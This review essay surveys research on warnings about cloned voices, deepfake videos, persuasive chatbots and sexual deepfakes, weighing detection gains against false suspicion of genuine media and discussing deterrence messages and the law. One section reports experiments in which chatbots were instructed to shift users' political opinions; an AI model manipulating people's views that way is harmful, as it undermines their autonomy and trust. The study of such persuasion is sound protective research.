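A warning about cloned voices or faked video can change how people treat genuine calls and videos as well as fake ones. Researchers therefore have to count both how often people trust a fake and how often they suspect something real. In most experiments, people judge recordings on a computer within minutes of reading the warning, with no money at stake, so the results are better evidence of how people judge recordings than of how they would act during a real scam.

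### Telling listeners what AI can do

Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Scotland, ran the most direct test of a warning about AI voices. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (Kirk, 2026) describes two experiments, each with 150 Scottish listeners who classified voices as human or AI. Kirk varied what they read beforehand.

An earlier study, *Eh? Aye!* (Kirk, 2025), showed that dialect affects these judgements. Scottish listeners tended to judge voices speaking Dundonian Scots, the dialect of Dundee, as human even when they were AI-generated. According to Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects*, Scottish participants correctly identified genuine voices 57% of the time and English participants 52%, so neither group did much better than guessing.

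Kirk's explanation is that people don't expect technology to speak like them if it has never understood them. Criminals could exploit this without cloning a particular person's voice. In Quinn's *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, Kirk gives the example of a caller whose local accent makes him sound as if he works at the nearby bank branch.

In the first experiment, Kirk tested messages about how well AI handles Scottish accents and dialects. Telling listeners that AI can reproduce them authentically made them significantly less likely to answer "human". In the second, some listeners read a warning about the risks of AI deception, and others read the same warning with the information about Scottish speech. The warning had a measurable effect only when it included that information.

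The messages made listeners more cautious but no better at telling the voices apart, according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. Quinn's article reports that the messages nearly doubled recognition of synthetic voices, but that figure is misleading on its own, because a listener who answered "AI" every time would recognise all of them.

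The experiment can't establish Kirk's claim to Quinn that warning people to be careful "does nothing". If Kirk divided the 150 listeners evenly between the two messages and a control group, each group had about 50 people, and the comparison would probably miss an effect smaller than a d of about 0.55. The other message may have succeeded partly because listeners read that AI can speak Scots just before they judged whether a Scottish voice was AI. That gave them a strong hint, which they wouldn't get when answering a real phone call.

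Kirk recommends "informing rather than alarming" people, but the experiments did not compare a frightening message with a calm one. News that a machine can imitate your neighbours may also be alarming. In Witte's terms, it could work by raising perceived susceptibility, since someone who is sure that a Dundonian voice must be human has no reason to apply a general warning to it. The news would be new information to many people. Nearly 46% of British adults in a Starling Bank survey cited by Abertay University did not know that voice-cloning scams exist.

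### Suspicion without better detection

Kirk's result is easier to understand with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells fake from real) from response bias (how readily they say "fake"). Recognising a fake counts as a hit, and calling a genuine voice fake counts as a false alarm. Sensitivity is:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who is only guessing has a d' of 0. Response bias is often measured by the criterion, c:

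$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

When c is 0, the listener is as likely to miss a fake as to mistake a genuine voice for one. A positive c means they lean towards judging voices genuine.

In an invented example, someone with a d' of 1 receives 1,000 calls, 10 of them with a fake voice. A warning lowers their criterion from 0.5 to 0 but leaves d' unchanged.

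| | Before the warning (c = 0.5) | After the warning (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake calls recognised, out of 10 | 5 | about 7 |
| Genuine calls suspected, out of 990 | 157 | 305 |
| Share of suspected calls that are fake | 3.1% | 2.2% |

The warning leads to about two more detections and 148 more false suspicions, or roughly 77 false suspicions for each extra fake recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what listeners do when they are suspicious. If they ring the person back on a number they already have, and each call takes three minutes, checking the 77 false suspicions takes nearly four hours in total.

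Abertay University, citing the trade body UK Finance, puts the average loss from a deepfake scam call at £595. If recognising a fake always prevented a loss of that size, accepting more false suspicions to catch more fakes would be worthwhile as long as each false suspicion cost less than about £7.70. A quick call to a relative probably costs less than that, but hanging up on a hospital, or on a bank that has spotted a stolen card, may cost far more. If only 1 call in 1,000 were fake, the break-even cost would drop to about 76p.

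The trade-off between detecting fakes and suspecting genuine callers improves greatly if people are suspicious only of calls that ask for money or login codes. Suppose that half of 1,000 such calls are fake. With the same d' and the same change in criterion, the listener would recognise 346 fakes instead of 250 and suspect 154 genuine callers instead of 79. That is 96 more detections for 75 more false suspicions. A warning about urgent requests for money should therefore lead people to suspect fewer genuine callers for each extra fake they detect than a warning that any voice might be fake, even if neither warning makes people better at telling fake voices from real ones.

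There are other reasons for warnings to focus on the caller's request. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) notes that participants in listening tests give the voice their full attention, so people on real calls may do worse. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) argues that signs which once marked a voice as human lose their value when AI can imitate them, so the cues people listen for may also be out of date. SecureLogix's *The Script, Not the Voice, Is What Makes AI Voice Phishing Work* (2026) describes research in which persuasive words, rather than how human the voice sounded, led people to comply. SecureLogix sells telephone security, and its summary is weaker evidence than the research itself, but the finding is plausible because a frightened grandmother is probably thinking about the accident rather than the sound quality.

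### Real videos that people stopped believing

Researchers have measured false suspicion of video more thoroughly, mostly with political clips. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments conducted with Americans in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Some saw the genuine recording and others saw a deepfake version. Half of each group saw text above the video warning that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly show people saying things they had never said.

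The warning increased participants' belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when the video was fake (d = 0.3) and by 0.73 points when it was genuine (d = 0.5). These increases did not differ significantly. Even without a warning, participants could not tell the two versions apart, and learning that deepfakes exist gave them no new way to do so.

The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the statement was likely to surprise them. Of those who saw a warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who saw no warning. The warning also left some people with a false belief about Romney, as the share who said he had ever supported women's access to abortion was 14.1 percentage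 points lower among those who saw it.

These figures probably overstate how much warnings reduce trust in ordinary videos. Ternovski and colleagues deliberately chose a surprising clip and put the warning directly above it, whereas most people read about deepfakes in the news and see a politician speak days or weeks later. But the news repeats such warnings far more often than an experiment can. Ternovski and colleagues describe their warning as alarmist, but they didn't test a calmer one, so the distrust could have come from the information rather than the tone.

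False suspicion can do serious harm outside politics. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer admitted relying on his "naked eye". People caught on camera can also exploit public doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

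*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific warning that still left viewers to find the fake themselves. About 1,100 people in Britain watched five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary when one of the clips was a deepfake (32.9%) than when all five were genuine (34.1%).

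Lewis and colleagues told a third group that at least one of the clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. It is unfair to compare this with the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random, because nearly half the group picked more than one clip and were counted as wrong even if they included the deepfake. Among those who chose a single clip, about four in ten were right, roughly double the rate expected by chance.

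The experiment therefore shows that people make many mistakes even after a warning, but not how much difference the warning made. Lewis and colleagues asked the groups without a warning about anything out of the ordinary, so nobody knows how many of them could have found the deepfake if asked to look for one.

### When viewers know that a video is fake

A platform can avoid some of this confusion by labelling a particular video as fake. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. But a video can still influence viewers even when it is correctly labelled.

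Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched what seemed to be secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say. A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

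The second experiment had the fullest set of comparisons. Its control group gave an average rating of −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video has been flagged as a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. The specific label reduced this effect by about 63%, to 0.91 points. The deepfake still influenced some people who believed the label. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw a labelled deepfake agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

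The third experiment produced a similar result with a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Viewers of the labelled deepfake gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for viewers of the unlabelled genuine video. This experiment had no control group, so it can't show exactly how much influence remained.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain part of the result. Carter existed only in the experiment, and participants may have treated his confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge, even if the footage was fake. They also had no other information about him, whereas a voter who sees a labelled deepfake of a real mayor knows other things about the mayor and can look up more.

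The general warning weakened the effect of the genuine confession as well as the fake one. Unlike the warning by Ternovski and colleagues, however, it did not make viewers more likely to call the genuine video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky's milder wording, which only asked people to be aware that deepfakes exist, may explain the difference. But the videos and participants also differed, and each of Clark and Lewandowsky's groups had only about 40 people.

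A larger experiment supports the main finding. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and was therefore likely to be false, considerably reduced judgements of guilt (d ≈ 0.76). But warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video did. Some of this remaining suspicion may have been reasonable, because "likely to be false" leaves open a chance that the accusation is true.

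PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged the reputations of real politicians, even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

### Tips that helped people spot fakes

Warnings have worked better when they gave people something to look for. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons on AI-generated images. The final sample was 1,112 Americans who had passed checks on their attention and honesty. Each judged 10 fake images and 5 real ones.

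People who received no lesson recognised 61.3% of the fakes. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and unreadable text, raised that to 68.8%. The same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. An explanation of how AI makes images, a game, and practice with feedback had no significant effect. Fraud games in Uganda and Britain had encouraging results, but this game's failure suggests that playing a game is not enough in itself.

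Geissler and colleagues say the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their evidence is inconclusive. People who saw the illustrated tips wrongly called 20.0% of real images fake, compared with 16.0% in the control group. The margin of error on this difference runs from about 1 percentage point fewer mistakes to 9 points more.

The published averages allow a rough check on whether people became more skilful or only more suspicious:

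| | No lesson | Illustrated tips |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images called fake | 61.3% | 74.3% |
| Real images called fake | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.09 |

They seem to have become both more ready to say "fake" and better at telling fakes from real images (greater sensitivity). If only their readiness to say "fake" had changed, they would have recognised about 71% of the fakes, so that change could account for 9 of the 13 points gained. But they would also have wrongly suspected about 23% of the real images instead of 20%. The gain in sensitivity was modest, and the estimate is imprecise because it comes from group averages, but it is more than Kirk's messages achieved.

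Two weeks later, none of the lessons had a statistically significant benefit. The illustrated tips may still have helped a little, as people who had seen them recognised 68.4% of a new set of fakes, compared with 63.5% in the control group. The tips will also become less useful as image generators improve and make fewer of the mistakes the tips describe.

Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough*, compared warnings, tips and a combination of the two, also with American participants. Tips improved people's detection of deepfakes and their self-efficacy, whether they came as text, an infographic or a video. Neither a warning alone nor a warning combined with tips had the same effect. It is surprising that adding a warning would make tips less effective, and this result would need to be replicated before campaigners drop warnings altogether. But it gives them no reason to think that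 a warning makes tips work better.

### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

The most favourable result for a plain warning concerns a different danger, chatbots that try to change people's political opinions. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026), 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political question and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few calm sentences warning that such systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate.

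The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale, though this varied widely between topics. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the movement by only about 2 points.

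Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand measured everything straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether a warning would still protect a voter two months later.

### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments differ largely because the researchers measured different things. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so participants could not wrongly resist a neutral one, and extra suspicion seemed to have no downside. Had some of the chatbots given balanced information, warned participants might have discounted that too, just as Ternovski's participants doubted a genuine speech. The small change in general trust is reassuring, but people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a particular piece of good advice. Orchinik and Rand say that future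 work should test this.

Their participants also had an easier task, because they knew they were talking to a machine, only had to give its arguments less weight, and already had opinions to fall back on. Kirk's listeners had to decide whether a voice was a machine at all. A warning can't give people that knowledge unless it describes a difference they can notice, as the tips about shadows and fingers did for a time.

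The two papers' results on influence are more similar than their titles suggest. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the label reduced the deepfake's influence by a somewhat larger proportion than Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the chatbots' influence. Clark and Lewandowsky stress how much influence remained, while Orchinik and Rand stress how much the warnings removed.

### Calling back and family code words

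Official advice on AI scams covers both how to spot a fake and how to check who is calling. In a public notice in December 2024, the FBI told people to look for distorted hands and faces, listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, and agree on a secret word with their family. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission advised people not to trust a voice that sounds like a relative's, and to ring the relative on a number they know to be theirs. StaySafeOnline's *AI Fools*, a campaign by the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, also promotes a "Safe Word" against cloned voices.

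Researchers have tested the advice to look for flaws more than other advice, with discouraging results. The benefit of the image tips was no longer statistically significant after two weeks. Quinn reports that Kirk cites studies in which training improved detection of AI-generated voices by just 3%. Some companies still recommend listening for faults. The security firm Total Defense, for example, lists flat emotion, unusual pauses and mismatched tone as warning signs. Someone who listens carefully and hears nothing odd may feel surer that the call is genuine. Visual checks are also useless to people who can't see the screen.

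People can call back without noticing a flaw in the voice or video. Sharon Brightwell's grandson did something similar when he checked his mother's location instead of judging the voice. Calling back also makes extra suspicion much less harmful, because a false alarm ends with a short conversation with a real relative. But no trial seems to have tested whether people told to call back do so when a caller using a cloned voice begs them to stay on the line. The closest evidence is the Ugandan fraud game, but it also taught things other than checking through a trusted channel.

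*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a study with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which researchers cloned one person's voice and used it in a call that appeared to come from that person's number. The combination was highly persuasive. Advice to "check the number" would fail against such a call because the phone displays the right name. Hanging up and dialling the saved number should still reach the real relative, unless they don't answer. Warnings therefore need to say what to do in that case, such as ringing another family member.

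The participants in that study saw code words as the only immediate defence against fake family emergencies, but the researchers did not test code words, and no published trial seems to have done so. Some families already use them. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and partially sighted people, one participant said her family had agreed on code words, without official guidance, after older people she knew received fake emergency calls.

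A code word is a sensible precaution because a fraudster who copies a voice from a Facebook video doesn't learn the word. But the grandmother may forget to ask for it, and a caller who doesn't know it can say that he is hurt and too upset to think. A real grandson may also forget it in an emergency, and she could then mistake him for a fraudster. Calling back needs no preparation and leaves less to remember, so it seems better to recommend it first, with the code word as a backup when nobody answers.

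Researchers could compare these options fairly cheaply by randomly assigning families to choose a code word, practise calling back or do neither, and then staging a call several months later. They would need to record whether anyone asks for the code word during the call, not just how many families chose one.

### Nobody has tested how frightening the warning should be

No published trial appears to have varied how frightening an AI warning is while keeping its facts and advice the same. Kirk compared a warning about risk with information about what AI can do, and Huang and Hu compared warnings with tips, so in both cases the messages differed in what they told people.

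In a British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 54% of men and 67% of women said they feared becoming the target of a deepfake scam. Frightening them further may achieve little. People who have never heard of voice cloning may need some reason to take an interest, but the survey can't show whether a frightening film would interest them more than a plain description would.

A trial comparing the two would need to test people months later, with genuine calls as well as fake ones. Faking a relative's accident would be hard to justify when people don't know they are in a study, so the fake calls might have to use a less upsetting pretence, such as a caller with a convincing local accent posing as a bank employee.

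## Warnings about sexual deepfakes and warnings aimed at possible offenders

Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice can hang up and ring back, but a woman whose colleague is making a fake nude of her usually doesn't know about it, so she has no similar chance to protect herself. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, points out that AI has made this abuse possible without any contact with the victim. According to Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026), one picture of a face is enough, and the fake takes minutes to make. Learning to spot fakes would not protect her either. Mahr (2026) explains in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that the main harm comes from people making and circulating the image without consent, whether or not it deceives anyone.

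A frightening message to possible victims can therefore recommend little beyond posting fewer photographs, which doesn't stop other people from posting pictures of them. People who aren't well known are also at risk. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of particular people, some of whom were Instagram users without large followings. Of more than 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women. In Witte's terms, a film about this danger would raise perceived threat while offering very low response efficacy, so many viewers would probably try not to think about it. Others might follow the advice by leaving social media altogether, which would help an abuser who wanted to silence them.

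### After an image appears

Victims can do more once they know an image exists. Adults can use StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, and people under 18 can use Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Software on the victim's device turns the picture into a short code, and the service shares only that code with participating companies. The companies look for matching pictures and can remove them. However, the victim needs a copy of the image, and websites that specialise in such images are unlikely to take part.

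American victims also have a new legal right under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is unrelated to the service of the same name. Platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid report. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

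An experiment from before the Act suggests that legal pressure matters. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims, since they would have to claim ownership of a picture that someone else made. The new duty should make X and other platforms act faster on reports of non-consensual nudity, but campaigners should check that platforms are meeting the deadline before promising removal within two days.

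Advice to be careful with photographs can also imply that victims were careless, much as the Grim Reaper film may have turned some viewers against people with HIV. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia digitally generated nudes and asked who was to blame for making and sharing them. Men held perpetrators less responsible than women did, and Americans blamed victims more than British or Australian participants did. The experiment varied the victim's race and gender but did not test a warning, so it shows that some of the audience is ready to blame victims but can't show whether campaigns increase that blame. A message about where to report an image is less likely to imply that victims were careless than one about what not to post.

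### Deutsche Telekom's film about Ella

Parents have some control over which photographs of their children appear online, so they can act on a warning. In July 2023 the telephone company Deutsche Telekom released *A Message from Ella*, a film about "sharenting", which means parents sharing details of their children's lives online. In the film, an AI-generated adult version of a nine-year-old girl confronts her parents with what could happen to the pictures they post of her. Deutsche Telekom's *Deepfake spot raises awareness of the issue of "sharenting"* says that the film stages and exaggerates a social experiment, and that an actress played Ella. Sexual deepfakes were only one of the dangers covered by the wider campaign, which also warned about hacking, facial recognition and paedophiles.

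The campaign also offered parents a social media filter that blurs children's faces into large pixels, according to the Gerety Awards, an advertising prize. Parents could use it and keep sharing family pictures, which may be easier than stopping.

*Without Consent*, a page by the advertising agency BBDO, reports 51 million views. The campaign's makers add on the advertising site Creativepool that Google searches for "sharenting" rose by 1,000% and that the German campaign page received more than 184,000 visits. The rise in searches may be less impressive than it sounds, because probably few people searched for the word before. The visits amount to about one for every 280 views, but many viewers lived outside Germany and had little reason to visit a German page.

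Creativepool also reports that 62% of parents who were not Telekom customers would consider becoming customers because of the company's commitment to data safety. That result is useful to a telephone company, but it does not measure children's safety. None of the published measures shows whether parents posted fewer pictures or used the filter. With parents' permission, Telekom could have compared the number of public photographs of children on the accounts of those who had seen the film and those who had not.

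A British campaign was more relevant to sexual deepfakes among teenagers. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Think Before You Share evaluation report* (2025), it aimed to help them resist pressure to share sexual images of themselves or anyone else. A teenager who never sends a nude can still be targeted with an app that makes one from a school photograph, but the request not to share other people's images also applies to fakes.

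### Who makes sexual deepfakes

The people best able to prevent a sexual deepfake are those who might make it. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which men and younger people were more likely to report making, sharing or threatening to share such images. Respondents who reported doing so most often said they had made the images to try out the technology or show off, and had shared them for fun. These answers may understate malice, because people may find it easier to admit to a joke than to a wish to humiliate someone.

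Attitudes seem to predict willingness to make sexual deepfakes better than personality does. In Marns and Hollett (2026), *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*, the best predictor among heterosexual men was a tendency to minimise or excuse harm. The men were more willing to make deepfakes of celebrities than of people they knew. The study used a questionnaire to measure willingness, not actual behaviour, and it can't show that changing these attitudes would change behaviour.

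Other offenders do not seem to be joking. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) sampled 1,000 opening posts from a request board on the anonymous website 4chan and classified 86% as requests for AI-made sexual images of real people, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Learning that a nudification app is illegal might stop a boy who thought it was legal, but a man who asks strangers for fake nudes of his colleague may already know that he is doing wrong.

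A warning to either of them differs from most fear appeals because efficacy is hardly a problem, since anyone can refrain from making a fake nude. The difficulty is perceived threat. A teenager may know that the penalty is severe but think he will never be caught, and an advertisement can't change that belief for long if the police rarely act.

### Scared Straight

The best-known attempt to frighten young people out of crime began in a New Jersey prison in the 1970s. Prisoners serving life sentences gave aggressive talks to teenage visitors, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary about the programme, *Scared Straight*, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months. The documentary had no comparison group, but more than 30 other places copied the programme.

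*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American trials of prison visits, published between 1967 and 1992, with 946 participants. The trials compared young people who visited a prison with others who received no programme, and nearly all assigned them at random. Seven trials reported how many people in each group offended again. In their combined results, the odds of offending were 1.72 times as high for those who had visited a prison (confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62).

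If 30% of a group would have offended without a visit, that odds ratio means about 42% would offend after one. It converts to a d of about 0.3, roughly the size of the average fear appeal's benefit, but here the effect is an increase in offending.

All seven results pointed towards harm, though only two were individually statistically significant. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of the visitors committed new offences, compared with 11% of the control group. Three of the 11 agencies that referred young people to that trial had not followed the random assignment. Leaving the trial out reduced the combined odds ratio to 1.47, with an interval of 1.03 to 2.11, so the evidence of harm does not depend on that trial.

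The trials also show why measuring attitudes isn't enough. In California, the visitors did better than the control group on all eight measures of attitude, yet police arrested 81% of them within a year, compared with 67% of the control group. In Illinois, all the participants, parents and teachers surveyed supported the visits, but the visitors had slightly more contact with the police afterwards.

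An advertisement is a much weaker experience than a prison visit, so it might do less harm and less good. The visits lasted hours and brought together teenagers who were mostly already in trouble with the law. Some may have admired the prisoners or treated the visit as a test of toughness. Not every programme set out to frighten, and the control groups received nothing, so the trials can't separate the effect of fear from that of the rest of the visit. The trials are strong evidence against taking teenagers to prison to scare them. They are also a good reason to test a frightening message about deepfakes on teenage boys, and measure what the boys do, before showing it widely.

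### Warnings just before an offence

A warning can also reach people as they are about to act. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) built a men's fitness website that carried advertisements for a fake pornography site. The advertisements promised free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

Each of the 528 people who clicked was randomly assigned by computer to one of three groups. One group went straight to the fake site's front page. Another first saw a text warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. The third saw the same text with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads an image and is then arrested.

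| | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the front page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The warnings multiplied the odds of turning back by 1.98 and 2.45, equivalent to a d of about 0.4 and 0.5. These are large effects for a sentence on a screen, especially as the participants didn't know they were in an experiment. An earlier trial by the same team had a similar result. Among people who clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, 73% of those shown no warning tried to enter the site, compared with about 50% of those shown a warning about police monitoring or the law.

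Some of the effect may have come from the interruption, since people in the warned groups had to get past an extra screen and some might have given up whatever was on it. Showing another group a neutral screen, such as a request to choose a language, would have shown how many.

The animation is the closest thing in this trial to frightening imagery, and it had no clear advantage over text alone. It did better by five percentage points, but the margin of error runs from about 4 points in favour of text alone to 15 points in favour of the animation. Prichard and colleagues had expected the animation to do better, and suggest that the text had already caught people's attention.

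The trial measured attempts to enter the site, not uploads. People who clicked "enter" saw a notice that the site was down for maintenance, so nobody knows how many had a picture ready to share. Some were probably just curious about the pornography, and those who turned back could have looked for another site. Prichard and colleagues believe most visitors were Australian men aged 18 to 32, but collected too little information to check. For legal and ethical reasons, they could not recruit minors, the group schools would most like to reach.

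Warnings can also direct people to help. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues tested messages shown to people who searched for child sexual abuse material on a dark web search engine, where users are largely anonymous. Changing the wording raised the share of people who clicked through to support services from 8.73% to 15.67%, and a message focused on harm did best. Clicking through doesn't mean that someone stopped offending, but the result suggests that a warning can influence people who have little fear of being identified.

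### Police advertisements in search results

British police have tried something similar with "booters", websites that charge $10 to $20 a month to knock other people's websites or internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The advertisements warned young people that these attacks are illegal.

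*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, on the reasonable assumption that many attackers choose targets in their own country.

| | Slope of the trend in Britain | Slope of the trend in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the advertisements | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks stopped growing in Britain while they grew faster in the United States. British attacks began to rise again a few months after the campaign ended.

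The campaign was not a randomised experiment, and other events in the same months may have affected the number of attacks. Just before the advertisements began, a British court sentenced a young man for his part in a large booter, and attacks on British targets fell by about 20% for three weeks. Police also shut down another large booter in April 2018. The effect of the sentence seems too brief to explain half a year without growth in attacks, but a comparison of two countries during one campaign can't rule out other causes.

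Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by challenging a common belief among users that the attacks are harmless and effectively legal, and they doubt that fear of punishment explains the result. Krebs on Security (2020), a news site about computer crime, reports that many booters claim to be lawful and that customers are eager to believe it. If they are right, the campaign succeeded by telling people something they didn't know, and a more frightening advertisement might have added nothing.

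The same approach could suit nudification tools. The Applied Social Media Lab cites a 2025 study in which searches for terms such as "nudify" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one such tool within the first 20 results. A teenager who finds an app that easily could reasonably assume it is legal, and a warning in the search results would reach him before he used it. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Nagaraj Rao and Thakur study how to design such messages for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones.

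### A lesson about harm

Researchers at University College Cork have tested a gentler message about sexual deepfakes. It takes about ten minutes and uses three short stories to encourage empathy with victims and correct myths, such as the belief that a fake harms nobody if viewers know it is fake. *Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three experiments with 1,628 people, some of them from groups more likely to offend. The message weakened belief in the myths and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or make sexual deepfakes. Intentions to watch were still lower at follow-ups between one week and one month later.

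The lesson addresses the attitudes that surveys suggest offenders use to excuse harm. One participant, quoted in University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), said it was not "judgmental or preachy". It may therefore provoke less reactance than a threat of arrest.

However, the study measured only intention, and people who have just spent ten minutes reading about victims can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. People also have to be willing to finish the lesson. A school can require that, but a search advertisement has to make its point in a sentence. A trial could compare the lesson with an equally long one about the law, then count how many people in each group follow a link to a mock nudification app a month later.

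### What a warning can truthfully say about the law

A warning about punishment has to be accurate, and the law differs between countries. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in May 2025 to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and never publishes it, so an American advertisement that said "making deepfakes is a crime" would be misleading.

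Eaton and colleagues note that South Korea has criminalised making sexual deepfakes. In 2025 the British Parliament passed a law making it an offence in England and Wales to create such images of adults. Making fake indecent images of children has been illegal there since the 1990s, and that older law is the most relevant one for a 15-year-old thinking of using an app to make a sexual image of a classmate.

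Campaigners can say less about the chance of being caught. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three websites after the House of Representatives passed the Act in April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. They compared sections for AI-made or requested sexual images with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections that had followed similar trends. One site's deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than expected. Activity also rose on the other two sites, though not in every section, and they found no sign that the sites were removing the material.

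Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that offenders knew about the law but were not deterred, but they did not measure what users knew. Some of the rise could have come from former MrDeepfakes users looking for a new site. AI tools were also improving quickly, so sections for AI images might have grown faster than other pornography even without a new law. The study ended in September 2025, before platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline. It shows that passing a law did not cause an immediate fall in posting on these sites, but not how people would respond to visible enforcement.

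A campaign that exaggerates the risk of arrest could lose credibility. Prichard and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which adolescents expected a warning that "police may be called" to be less effective than adults did, perhaps because the adolescents knew enough about technology to doubt it. They have less reason to doubt a plain statement that sharing a fake nude of a classmate is a crime.
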